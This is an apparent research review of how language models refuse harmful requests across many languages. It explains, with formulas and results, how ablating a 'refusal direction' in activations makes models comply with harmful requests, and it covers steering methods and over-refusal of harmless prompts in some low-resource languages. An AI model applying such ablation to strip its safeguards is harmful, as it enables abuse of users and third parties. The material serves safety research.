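Feature graphs suggest that the output language is settled late. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to locate where this happens more precisely. They paired a prompt in a translation direction the model handles well, such as Hindi to English, with a prompt for the same sentence in a direction it handles badly, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied it from a prompt with an unrelated sentence. If the control works equally well, the copied vector carries a language but not the content.

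In Gemma 3 4B, copying at layer 16 switched most outputs to English, and the unrelated sentence worked just as well as the matching one. At layer 17, the matching sentence worked better. The same happened with multiple-choice questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. Copying from the run with the right answer gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from an unrelated question never did much better than chance.

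| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content transfers | Other target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer interpret the first stage as an English default. But the English signal came from prompts that asked for English, so patching alone doesn't show that a model asked for Chinese passes through English first. The evidence for the late stage also comes from few cases. In Gemma, copying changed Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish in at most 12% of cases and Ukrainian to Russian in at most 8%, although a separate logit-lens test supported the same order. There is stronger evidence that language and content occur in close succession in all three models.

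When they copied the full vector, 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs switched to English, but when they added English SAE features and removed those for the other language, the figure was only 0% to 5%. The language switch works like a single direction that doesn't break down into a few features. A transcoder might represent it better than an SAE does, but a feature graph could still leave much of it in the error terms.

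### From antonyms to refusals

None of these computations is a safety decision. *When Meanings Meet*, a 2026 study of how shared concepts develop during training, used word translation and warns that more complex tasks, such as reasoning and open-ended writing, may work differently. The languages are also a favorable sample, because English, French and Chinese all have plenty of training text. Results for them are weak evidence about Zulu or Hmong.

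If refusal follows the same three phases, a model could recognize a harmful request with shared features in the middle layers and still fail to refuse in a particular language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) offers some support from Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The paper compares the experts most involved in processing harmful prompts in English and in Indian languages. Their overlap (shared experts divided by all distinct ones) was 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 at layer 18, where much of the push toward refusal arises. Late layers tend to be more language-specific for any text, so some of this drop may be unrelated to refusal. Studies of individual safety features by layer address the question more directly.

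Attribution graphs may also omit the parts that matter most for refusal. Because they freeze attention, they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. Even in the "small" example, the crucial step from "opposite" to "large" seems to work by changing where heads attend, so it doesn't appear as an ordinary connection in the graph. In Sarvam-30B, one attention layer works against refusal, and damping it makes the model refuse more. A graph could include that layer's output and still not explain why the layer produces it for one language and not another.

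Reconstruction error is a second problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal features got their input. Text in a language the transcoder has rarely seen could cause the same problem. Even on ordinary text, only 61% of the prompt's influence on the output passed entirely through features in their best transcoder for the 18-layer model. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

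An early cross-layer feature can write directly to many later layers, so a graph may also show a single step where the original model takes two. This would be a serious error in a study of refusal, because the graph could merge recognizing harm and acting on it into one connection, and would then no longer show which of them failed.

A graph normally includes only active features. If a model answers a harmful request in Bengali because its refusal features did not activate, the graph will omit them. Researchers would have to identify those features using an English prompt that the model refuses, add them to the Bengali graph, and look for what failed to activate them or what suppressed them.

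## The refusal direction, tested in 14 languages and then in three more

Most researchers who study refusal use a simpler tool than an attribution graph. They work with a single direction in the residual stream, which they can remove or add while the model runs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used English prompts to find such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). Later researchers repeated the test in 14 languages, and then in three more that have far less text online.

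### A difference between two averages

The direction comes from a subtraction. The researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and average within each set:

**r** = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

Anything equally common in both sets, such as long sentences, tends to cancel out. If an activation had only two numbers and the two averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), **r** would be (4, 0), which points along the first axis.

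Ablating the direction changes every activation **x** as follows, where **u** is **r** scaled to length 1:

new activation = **x** − (**x**·**u**)**u**.

In the example, an activation of (6, 3) becomes (0, 3). Adding **r** does the reverse, moving a harmless prompt's activation from (1, 3) to (5, 3), about where the harmful prompts lie.

If ablating the direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, then refusal depends on that direction. If adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, then the direction is enough to trigger refusal. Arditi and colleagues found both effects in English.

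Ablation could also reduce refusals by damaging the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, checked for this in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the English refusal direction cut refusals from 99% to 2% and barely changed accuracy on a general-knowledge test (68.5% to 68.0%). They also tried removing two directions calculated the same way elsewhere in the network. After they removed one, the refusal rate was 100%. Removing the other cut refusals to 55%, but accuracy on science questions fell from 52% to 33%. A partial fall in refusals is therefore weak evidence that a direction is related to refusal.

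Arditi and colleagues caution that they don't know what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of removing or adding it. Later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), disputes that one direction is the whole mechanism.

### Baseline refusal in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues machine-translated the English prompts into 13 other languages, from seven language families and in seven scripts altogether. They call the dataset PolyRefuse. Each language has 572 harmful test prompts. The researchers translated the models' answers back into English, and WildGuard, an open safety classifier, labeled each one as a refusal or as compliance. These are the compliance rates before any intervention, for nine of the languages:

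| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Dutch | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba has the highest rate in all three models, as its scarce training text would suggest. Japanese and Korean have the next highest rates in every model, which is more surprising because both have plenty of text online.

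Official language support explains little of the pattern, even if developers focus their safety work on the languages they support. Meta lists eight for Llama 3.1: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Japanese and Korean are not on the list, but neither are Dutch and Russian, where Llama complied with under 4% of requests. Thai is on the list, and Llama complied with 10% of requests in it. Alibaba lists both Japanese and Korean for Qwen2.5, which still complied with more than a fifth of the requests in each.

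Grammar is another possible explanation. Japanese and Korean both put the verb last and attach long series of suffixes to it, and no other language in the dataset does both. But large gaps also appear between languages with similar grammar. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) found in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests in Polish, 13% in Czech and 34% in Slovenian, which are all Slavic languages. They generated the requests separately in each language, so differences between the requests may explain some of the gap. In the 70-billion-parameter version, Polish and Slovenian were only four percentage points apart.

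Translation may also contribute. One English prompt contains the command "Create a social media campaign", but the Japanese and Korean versions use statements, roughly "carries out a campaign" and "makes a campaign". A model might be less likely to read these as requests. However, the German version isn't a command either, and Gemma 2 refused this prompt in all of these languages. Wang and colleagues' published translation checks show nothing unusual about Korean and don't cover Japanese. Vij and colleagues also found weak safeguards in both languages with other prompts and models, so poor translation in PolyRefuse is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The amount of safety training in each language seems the most likely cause, but developers don't publish those figures.

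### An English direction that works in Thai

Wang and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families responded to harmful requests in the other languages. Compliance rose sharply in every language where the model had refused reliably before. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 already complied with 57% of the requests, compliance rose to 87%.

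The team also took directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts, because this result alone could mean that the models compute refusal through English, as some researchers believe they do for other computations. Removing any one of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language in which the models reliably refused. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also worked well across languages. The direction from Yoruba mostly did not, although it worked somewhat better in Gemma 2, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

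Adding the English direction had the opposite effect, reducing Gemma 2's compliance to 0% in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

This result reaches the second of the levels described earlier for how well an explanation carries over, where the same intervention works. It is strong evidence because ablation changes only one direction among thousands and leaves the language of the prompt alone. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) extended the English–Chinese comparison to LLaDA 8B, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, and found that the input language made little difference in the middle of the model's processing.

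Compliance overstates harm, though, because WildGuard's label covers only whether the model refused. When asked in Korean for a campaign to shame overweight people, Gemma 2 refused before the ablation but afterwards planned a campaign that encouraged people to feel good about their bodies. This counts as compliance. Wang and colleagues say such answers are a fairly small share of the total.

Results from Krasnodębska and colleagues suggest that removing the refusal direction can affect languages less evenly when harmful content is the measure. They tested a public version of Llama 8B from which others had permanently removed a refusal direction. It gave harmful answers to 75% of English requests and 79% of Polish ones, but only 26% of German ones. Because they did not remove the direction themselves, there is no way to tell whether it matters less in German or the modified model differs in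 some other way. Refusal learned in English does spread to related languages, though not completely. After they trained this model to refuse again using only English examples, harmful answers fell to an average of 2.5% across 12 European languages. The same training worked less well in the 70-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 20% of Slovenian requests.

### Parallel directions and a puzzling score

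Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions from different languages are roughly parallel, which may explain why a direction from Thai removes refusal in German. The cosine similarity between these directions peaks near the layer that gave the best refusal direction, at about layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B and between layers 19 and 23 in Gemma 2.

Parallel directions do not explain why models refuse less often outside English. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in other languages, so the model has a harder time telling them apart. They measure this with the silhouette score. For one prompt, let *a* be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group (harmful or harmless) and *b* its average distance to the prompts in the other group. Then

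silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The researchers average this over all prompts. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 8B alongside its compliance rates.

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% |
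| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% |

English has the best separation and the fewest harmful answers, as the explanation predicts. Among the other four languages, the relationship is almost the reverse. Llama complied with harmful requests most often in Yoruba, which has the highest separation score of the four, and least often in German, which has the lowest.

Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to compact groups that are still poorly separated. This is possible because the score measures the gap relative to the spread. Suppose a typical prompt in one language is 4 units from its own group and 5 from the other, for a score of (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. In a second language, the distances are 1 and 1.5, for a score of 0.33. The second language scores higher even though its gap is half as large. If refusal starts only when an activation moves far enough along the refusal direction, the absolute gap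 matters more than the relative one.

The silhouette score also counts differences in every direction, including ones unrelated to refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, so their topics and style could separate them even if the model did not represent harmfulness. For both reasons, the score is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse. It matches refusal behavior better in Gemma 2, since Yoruba has the lowest score there, at 0.230.

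In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between harmful prompts that a model had answered and those it had refused. Subtracting this difference from the activations on the answered prompts made Llama refuse all of them in German, Russian and Thai, although it still answered 21% in Korean. Adding it to the activations on the refused prompts made Llama answer between 21% and 100% of them, depending on the language. An activation's position between the two groups therefore affects refusal. But the German test involved only about 20 answered prompts, and the researchers report no results for Yoruba, the language that most needs explaining.

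In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) fitted five refusal directions in three models. They found that only the main direction carried over between languages, and that there was almost no separation along it in the lowest-resource languages.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Wang and colleagues conclude that a refusal direction transfers regardless of a language's resource level. Their evidence is weak, because Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, and its direction was the one that failed. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added three languages and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5 14B.

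Belarusian is a Slavic language close to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia and, like Turkish, forms words by adding series of suffixes. Tajik is a variety of Persian written in Cyrillic. On a widely used scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba, which is in class 2. Belarusian is in class 3, the same as Thai, so it adds less to the low-resource evidence than the other two.

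Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova calls Belarusian "partially aligned". Wang and colleagues used a looser standard, calling Thai safety-aligned even though Qwen2.5 7B complied with 21% of Thai requests. Belarusian would arguably count as safety-aligned by that standard.

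These baselines make the ablation results hard to read. Removing a perfect refusal direction can raise compliance in Tajik by only eight points, because the model already answers 92% of requests. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Ivanova corrects for it by calculating how much of the available room, or headroom, the ablation used up:

headroom closed = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

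A value of 1 means that all remaining refusals disappeared, and 0 means that nothing changed. Take the Bashkir direction, removed while the model answers Bashkir requests. Compliance afterwards is 72%, which looks like a successful attack until one compares it with the 88% before. The formula gives

(0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = −0.157 / 0.121 ≈ −1.3.

Ablating the supposed refusal direction raised the share of requests the model refused from 12% to 28%.

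The table gives compliance after ablation for every combination, with the headroom closed in brackets.

| Direction taken from | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
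| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The English direction removed most of the remaining refusals in all four languages. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English and increased refusals in Bashkir and Tajik.

The Tajik direction is harder to classify. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably changes refusal in any language. But ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, far more than chance could explain, and in English from 5% to 33%. The direction may contain part of the refusal signal, or ablating it may have damaged the model in a way that reduces refusals, as one of the comparison directions did in Llama. Testing the model's general accuracy after the ablation would help decide between these explanations.

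The headroom formula has a weakness too, because it magnifies small changes when compliance is already near 100%. A rise of one percentage point adds 0.01 to the value in English and 0.125 in Tajik. The 0.13 for the Belarusian direction in Bashkir comes from a rise of 1.6 points, and the confidence interval for the compliance rate after ablation, 86.9% to 92.1%, includes the starting rate. The lowest possible value also differs by language. A model that went from its usual behavior to refusing everything would get −0.05 in English and about −7 in Bashkir. The −1.3 reflects a real increase in refusals, but it shouldn't be compared with values in other columns.

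Adding the English direction split the languages similarly, lowering compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

### Why a language with few refusals gives a bad direction

A difference of averages picks up whatever distinguishes the two sets of prompts. In a language where the model refuses nearly every harmful request, refusal is a large part of that difference. Where the model rarely refuses, other things dominate. As a rough model, let **R** be the shift in activations that goes with refusing, p the share of harmful prompts that cause it, and **d** every other average difference between the two sets, such as topic. Then

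**r** ≈ **d** + p**R**.

Suppose **R** has length 10 and **d** is perpendicular to **R** with length 3. With p = 0.95, as in English, the cosine between **r** and **R** is 0.95. With p = 0.12, as in Bashkir, the cosine is only 0.37, and removing **r** mostly removes something other than refusal.

Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by dropping harmful prompts that the model seems unlikely to refuse, judging by how its answer is likely to begin. In a language with few refusals, this leaves few prompts to average. The researchers also test possible directions and choose the one whose removal reduces refusals the most, but this test is unreliable when there are few refusals to reduce.

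The opening of an answer can also be misleading. Qwen and Gemma usually start their refusals of Yoruba requests with a Yoruba word for "I", but Llama typically starts with the English "I". Llama probably refuses these requests in English, so its Yoruba direction may combine refusing with switching to English.

Two comparisons suggest that grammar is not the main obstacle to transfer. The English direction closed 81% of the headroom in Bashkir, while the Bashkir direction closed 1% in English. If typological distance alone limited transfer, these results should be similar, because the distance is the same both ways. An effect of typology would look more like the one Rahbar found for verb agreement, where probes transferred less well as the distance between two languages grew.

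Bashkir also resembles Japanese and Korean in putting the verb last and adding several suffixes to it. The Japanese and Korean directions worked well across languages, in models that usually refuse in those two languages. The comparison is loose because Ivanova used a larger Qwen model than Wang and colleagues did, but it supports the same conclusion.

Grammar could still affect how a good direction works in a distant language. Adding the English direction has a weak effect in Bashkir and Tajik, which might be due to grammar, the model's poor understanding of the language, or the wrong choice of layer. The Bashkir direction is nearly perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, and is most similar to it around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction is most similar to the English one around layers 20 to 25. Both languages may therefore have some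 refusal signal at other layers.

### What a low cosine does not show

The same problem affects studies that compare directions without intervening. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, calculated harmful-minus-harmless directions in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. Native speakers corrected the translated prompts and rewrote them to fit local culture. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, the cosine with the English direction was usually between −0.15 and 0.15. The rewritten prompts gave similar results, so stilted translation probably doesn't explain the low cosines.

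Oppong and colleagues conclude that these models have no universal representation of harm, but their evidence doesn't establish this. If a model rarely refuses in Hausa, the Hausa direction will contain little of the refusal signal and should have a low cosine similarity with the English one, even if the model uses the same mechanism whenever it does refuse. Ivanova reports a similar case, in which the Bashkir and English directions had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 at layer 30, but removing the English direction still eliminated most Bashkir refusals.

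The most informative result is the exception, Swahili. With the same prompts, the cosine was 0.46 in Llama, −0.02 in Qwen2.5 and −0.15 in Mistral. Swahili grammar is the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from the models, most likely from how much Swahili was in their training data and whether their safety training extended to it.

### Many kinds of grammar, few scarce languages

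The two intervention studies have opposite strengths. Wang and colleagues tested several model families and languages as different as Arabic, Korean and Thai, and they make a good case that differences in grammar and script do not prevent a refusal direction from working in another language. Their claim about resource level is much weaker because it depends on Yoruba alone.

Ivanova's study fills part of that gap with one model and three languages. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three languages and checked the machine-translated prompts using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. This check is weakest for Bashkir. If some Bashkir prompts lost their harmful meaning in translation, the 88% baseline is too high and the Bashkir direction is worse than it would have been with good prompts. The success of the English direction is more secure, because it does not depend on averaging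 activations from Bashkir text.

Neither study relates its transfer rates to typological distance or tokenizer fertility. A later extension of this kind of test to 23 languages focuses instead on whether models recognize the harm in requests they answer. Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik all have both scarce training text and rare refusals, so we can't tell from these languages which of the two degrades the direction. Separating them requires a language with little training text in which the model still refuses reliably. Belarusian comes closest, but the model could be relying on Belarusian's similarity to Russian. Bashkir has less of this advantage because its main link to Russian is borrowed words.

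## Harmful requests that are recognized but not refused

Adding the English refusal direction makes a model refuse more often in Bashkir and Tajik, so at least part of the refusal mechanism works in those languages. Researchers disagree about why this mechanism so rarely activates on its own. Wang and colleagues argue that, outside English, harmful and harmless prompts lie too close together for the model to tell them apart. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto argue that the activations do separate the two kinds of prompt, and that the model fails later, when it should use this information to refuse.

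### Refusal in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues added nine languages to PolyRefuse and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They grouped the languages by share of Common Crawl, with the usual cut-offs of 1% and 0.1%. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused, with the share of harmless requests it refused in brackets.

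| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% (0.4%) | 97.9% (2.0%) | 92.7% (0.4%) |
| Swahili | 22.9% (9.0%) | 86.2% (1.0%) | 38.6% (0.8%) |
| Amharic | 4.4% (5.4%) | 72.7% (14.4%) | 9.8% (7.0%) |
| Burmese | 29.5% (8.4%) | 54.9% (3.8%) | 40.2% (8.0%) |
| Khmer | 31.1% (7.0%) | 74.3% (5.4%) | 44.8% (5.2%) |
| Sinhala | 41.4% (11.6%) | 67.0% (5.8%) | 40.9% (4.8%) |
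| Yoruba | 43.5% (39.8%) | 66.6% (30.4%) | 20.8% (9.8%) |

Qwen refuses more harmful requests in Yoruba than in any other low-resource language, but the figures in brackets show that it refuses almost as many harmless ones, so it hardly distinguishes between them. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. The model seemed safe mainly because it could barely write Hausa. An automatic judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was helpful on only about a quarter of benign prompts.

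GPT-4o-mini classified the responses in the 23-language study as refusals or answers. People checked 600 of these labels, 100 in each low-resource language, and agreed with 92.5% of them (a kappa of 0.79). In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labeled a response a refusal and the human labeled it an answer, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a little lower than those in the table.

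The audit left out the better-resourced languages, where the choice of judge can matter much more. GPT-4o-mini classified 50.5% of Llama's answers to harmful Korean requests as refusals, while PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier, classified 95.6% as refusals. The Japanese figures were 57.0% and 95.3%. A third judge, Qwen3Guard, was much closer to GPT-4o-mini. The weak refusal that Wang and colleagues also found in Japanese and Korean may therefore depend partly on what counts as refusing. The low-resource gap is better supported. PolyGuard has no scores for those languages, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3Guard gave average refusal rates within four points of each other for every model in the four languages that both covered.

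### Perfect ranking and no refusals

To measure recognition, Aziz and colleagues calculate a "harmfulness direction" in much the same way as a refusal direction, but from prompts in all ten high-resource languages. A prompt's harmfulness score is the projection of its activation onto this direction.

The scores separate harmful from harmless prompts well in low-resource languages. Most AUCs were above 0.85, and even the lowest were far above 0.5, including in languages where the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

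An invented example shows how this could stop a model from refusing. Suppose harmful English prompts score near 7, harmless English prompts score near 1, and the model refuses once the score reaches 5. In Swahili, harmful prompts score near 3 and harmless ones near 1. Every harmful Swahili prompt outscores every harmless one, so the AUC is 1, but the model refuses none of the harmful prompts because the threshold that works in English is too high for Swahili. Yoo and colleagues' English cut-off for the assistant persona failed for a similar reason.

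The example can also reconcile high AUCs with poor silhouette scores, which count differences unrelated to harm as well. Suppose half the prompts in each group are about computers and half about medicine, and the two topics lie 20 units apart in a direction unrelated to harm. A harmful Swahili prompt is then 0 units from half of its own group and 20 from the other half, for an average of 10. It is 2 units from harmless prompts on the same topic and √(2² + 20²) ≈ 20.1 from the rest, for an average of about 11.05. The silhouette score is

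(11.05 − 10) / 11.05 ≈ 0.10.

The same calculation for English, where harmful and harmless prompts are 6 units apart, gives a silhouette score of 0.26. The AUC is 1 in both languages. Ivanova measured silhouette scores of 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.05 to 0.09 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. Scores that low can occur with good ranking, but they don't show that the ranking is good.

If low scores prevent refusal, raising them should restore it. Aziz and colleagues added growing multiples of the harmfulness direction while Qwen processed harmful prompts. Refusal rose in the low-resource languages, which needed larger multiples than the high-resource languages to reach peak refusal. This fits the example, where Swahili prompts need two more units to reach the threshold. It is weaker evidence that the model had recognized the harm, because adding such a direction can also make a model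 refuse harmless requests.

Results with other languages are mixed. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, similarly used an English refusal direction and improved refusal in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. Mistral and Qwen stayed useful on legitimate requests, but Llama 3 8B overcorrected badly. In Arabic, the method failed in every model at every strength. Faruna attributes this to a mismatch in geometry, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Wang and colleagues removed refusal in Arabic using an English direction.

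### Recalibrating with 64 examples

Adding the same amount to every prompt is not a safe repair. In the example, harmful and harmless English prompts differ by 6. Adding 6 to every Swahili prompt would raise the harmful ones to 9 and the harmless ones to 7, and the model would refuse them all. A useful method has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones first.

Aziz and colleagues do this with a small classifier applied to the activations. They calculate a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages and give the classifier a prompt's position along each direction. They train it on prompts from those languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and use the same data to set its cut-off. During generation, they add the harmfulness direction if the classifier labels the prompt harmful and remove it otherwise. With a cut-off of 2 in the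 example, harmful Swahili prompts would rise from 3 to 9 and harmless ones would fall from 1 to 0.

They judge the result by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. Across the three models and six low-resource languages, selectivity averaged 54.5 percentage points with their method and 34.0 without it. They also adapted two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, and gave them the same data, but both are weak baselines. CAST averaged 33.6, no improvement over the unmodified models, and AdaSteer averaged 6.8 and made the models refuse more than half of all harmless requests. The unmodified models are a more informative comparison. Relative to them, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, a large gain but still well short of the 87.9% in high-resource languages.

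Llama benefited only when the classifier was also trained on the target language. With training data from high-resource languages only, selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6 in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but fell from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama. In Khmer, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. This may be because, as in the example, an English cut-off of 4 would label Swahili prompts with a score of 3 as harmless, and the method would then remove the little signal they had. Adding the 64 target-language examples raised Llama's average selectivity to 41.5, and its selectivity was higher than the unmodified model's in all six languages.

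The examples don't always have to come from the target language. For Gemma, the classifier did almost as well with examples from a different low-resource language (an F1 score of 0.908, where 1 is perfect) as with examples from the target language (0.912). In that model, the downward shift may be similar across languages with little training text, whatever their grammar. For Llama, the score fell much more, from 0.804 to 0.628. Aziz and colleagues found no stable pattern by language family or script, but they rightly say that six languages are too few for conclusions about typology.

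The remaining failures had different causes in Gemma and Qwen. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, but only 32% of those that Qwen still answered. In the other 68%, the classifier flagged the request and the method added the direction, but Qwen answered anyway. This was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, yet Qwen still answered more than half of all harmful requests. A better threshold would not fix these failures. Adding the direction more strongly might, or the problem might lie in a later step that the harmfulness direction doesn't control.

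### One method under two names

We can't tell what researchers measured from the names "harmfulness" and "refusal" alone, even though they sound like separate stages. The table shows how five studies built their directions.

| Study | Name of the direction | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Refusal | Harmful and harmless prompts, after dropping harmful ones the model seemed unlikely to refuse |
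| Aziz and colleagues | Harmfulness | Harmful and harmless prompts, pooled over ten languages |
| Oppong and colleagues | Refusal | Harmful and harmless prompts |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Refusal | Prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, in English |
| *Decided Upstream, Written Late* | Harm | Harmful prompts and matched harmless ones, while the model reads the prompt |
| *Decided Upstream, Written Late* | Refusal | Answers that refused and answers that complied, at the point where the model gives its verdict |

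The first two directions have different names but come from nearly the same subtraction, so evidence that one works across languages is largely evidence about the other as well. Neither study alone can show that recognition succeeds while refusal fails, because that requires two directions built from different comparisons.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan built a harm direction and a refusal direction for Sarvam-30B, a model made for English and Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the harm direction from English had a cosine of about 0.90 with those from Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with absolute cosines of at most 0.10. Recognizing harm and refusing therefore look like separate steps in this model.

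The gap between harmful and harmless prompts was also larger in English, at 37.4 units compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. This matches the invented example, in which the direction is shared but the signal is weaker. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at each step of the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of the benign ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Adding the harm direction only once, while the model read the prompt, had no effect on the output.

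This is the best evidence that a model can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it, because the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones and the intervention was selective. But it comes from a single reasoning model that writes 90% to 95% of its hidden reasoning in Latin script, apparently in English, even when it answers in an Indian language. Its developers also built it for Indian languages, so the result is weak evidence about how a general model handles Amharic or Yoruba.

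### Harmless requests that look harmful

The high AUCs in the 23-language study come from an easy comparison, because the harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, first reproduced the high AUCs with prompts like these. They then switched to XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording, such as a question about killing a computer process. (Their description of the data at one point calls the unsafe prompts safe, probably by mistake.)

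For each comparison, they trained a probe on English activations and applied it to nine other languages. The table shows some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
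| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya Expanse 8B gave similar results. In Amharic, the English probe was barely better than guessing when the harmless prompts looked dangerous. If some harmless Swahili prompts in the invented example also scored 3, no cut-off could separate them from the harmful ones. The recalibration method might then make the model refuse many legitimate questions. Aziz and colleagues didn't test the method on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

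Balani and Panda's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. They trained no probe on Amharic activations, so the model may separate harmful and harmless prompts in Amharic in a way that an English probe can't detect. The English probe was also trained on only 450 examples, with 3,584 numbers per activation, so it could easily depend on details specific to English.

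Translation is another concern because the meaning of these prompts often depends on a single word. Translating a figurative "kill" literally could turn a safe question into a strange or violent one. Balani and Panda used a small open translation model and checked it by translating the prompts back and counting the character sequences they shared with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese did about equally well on this check, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Poor overall translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in Telugu, but the check could easily miss a mistranslation of one crucial word.

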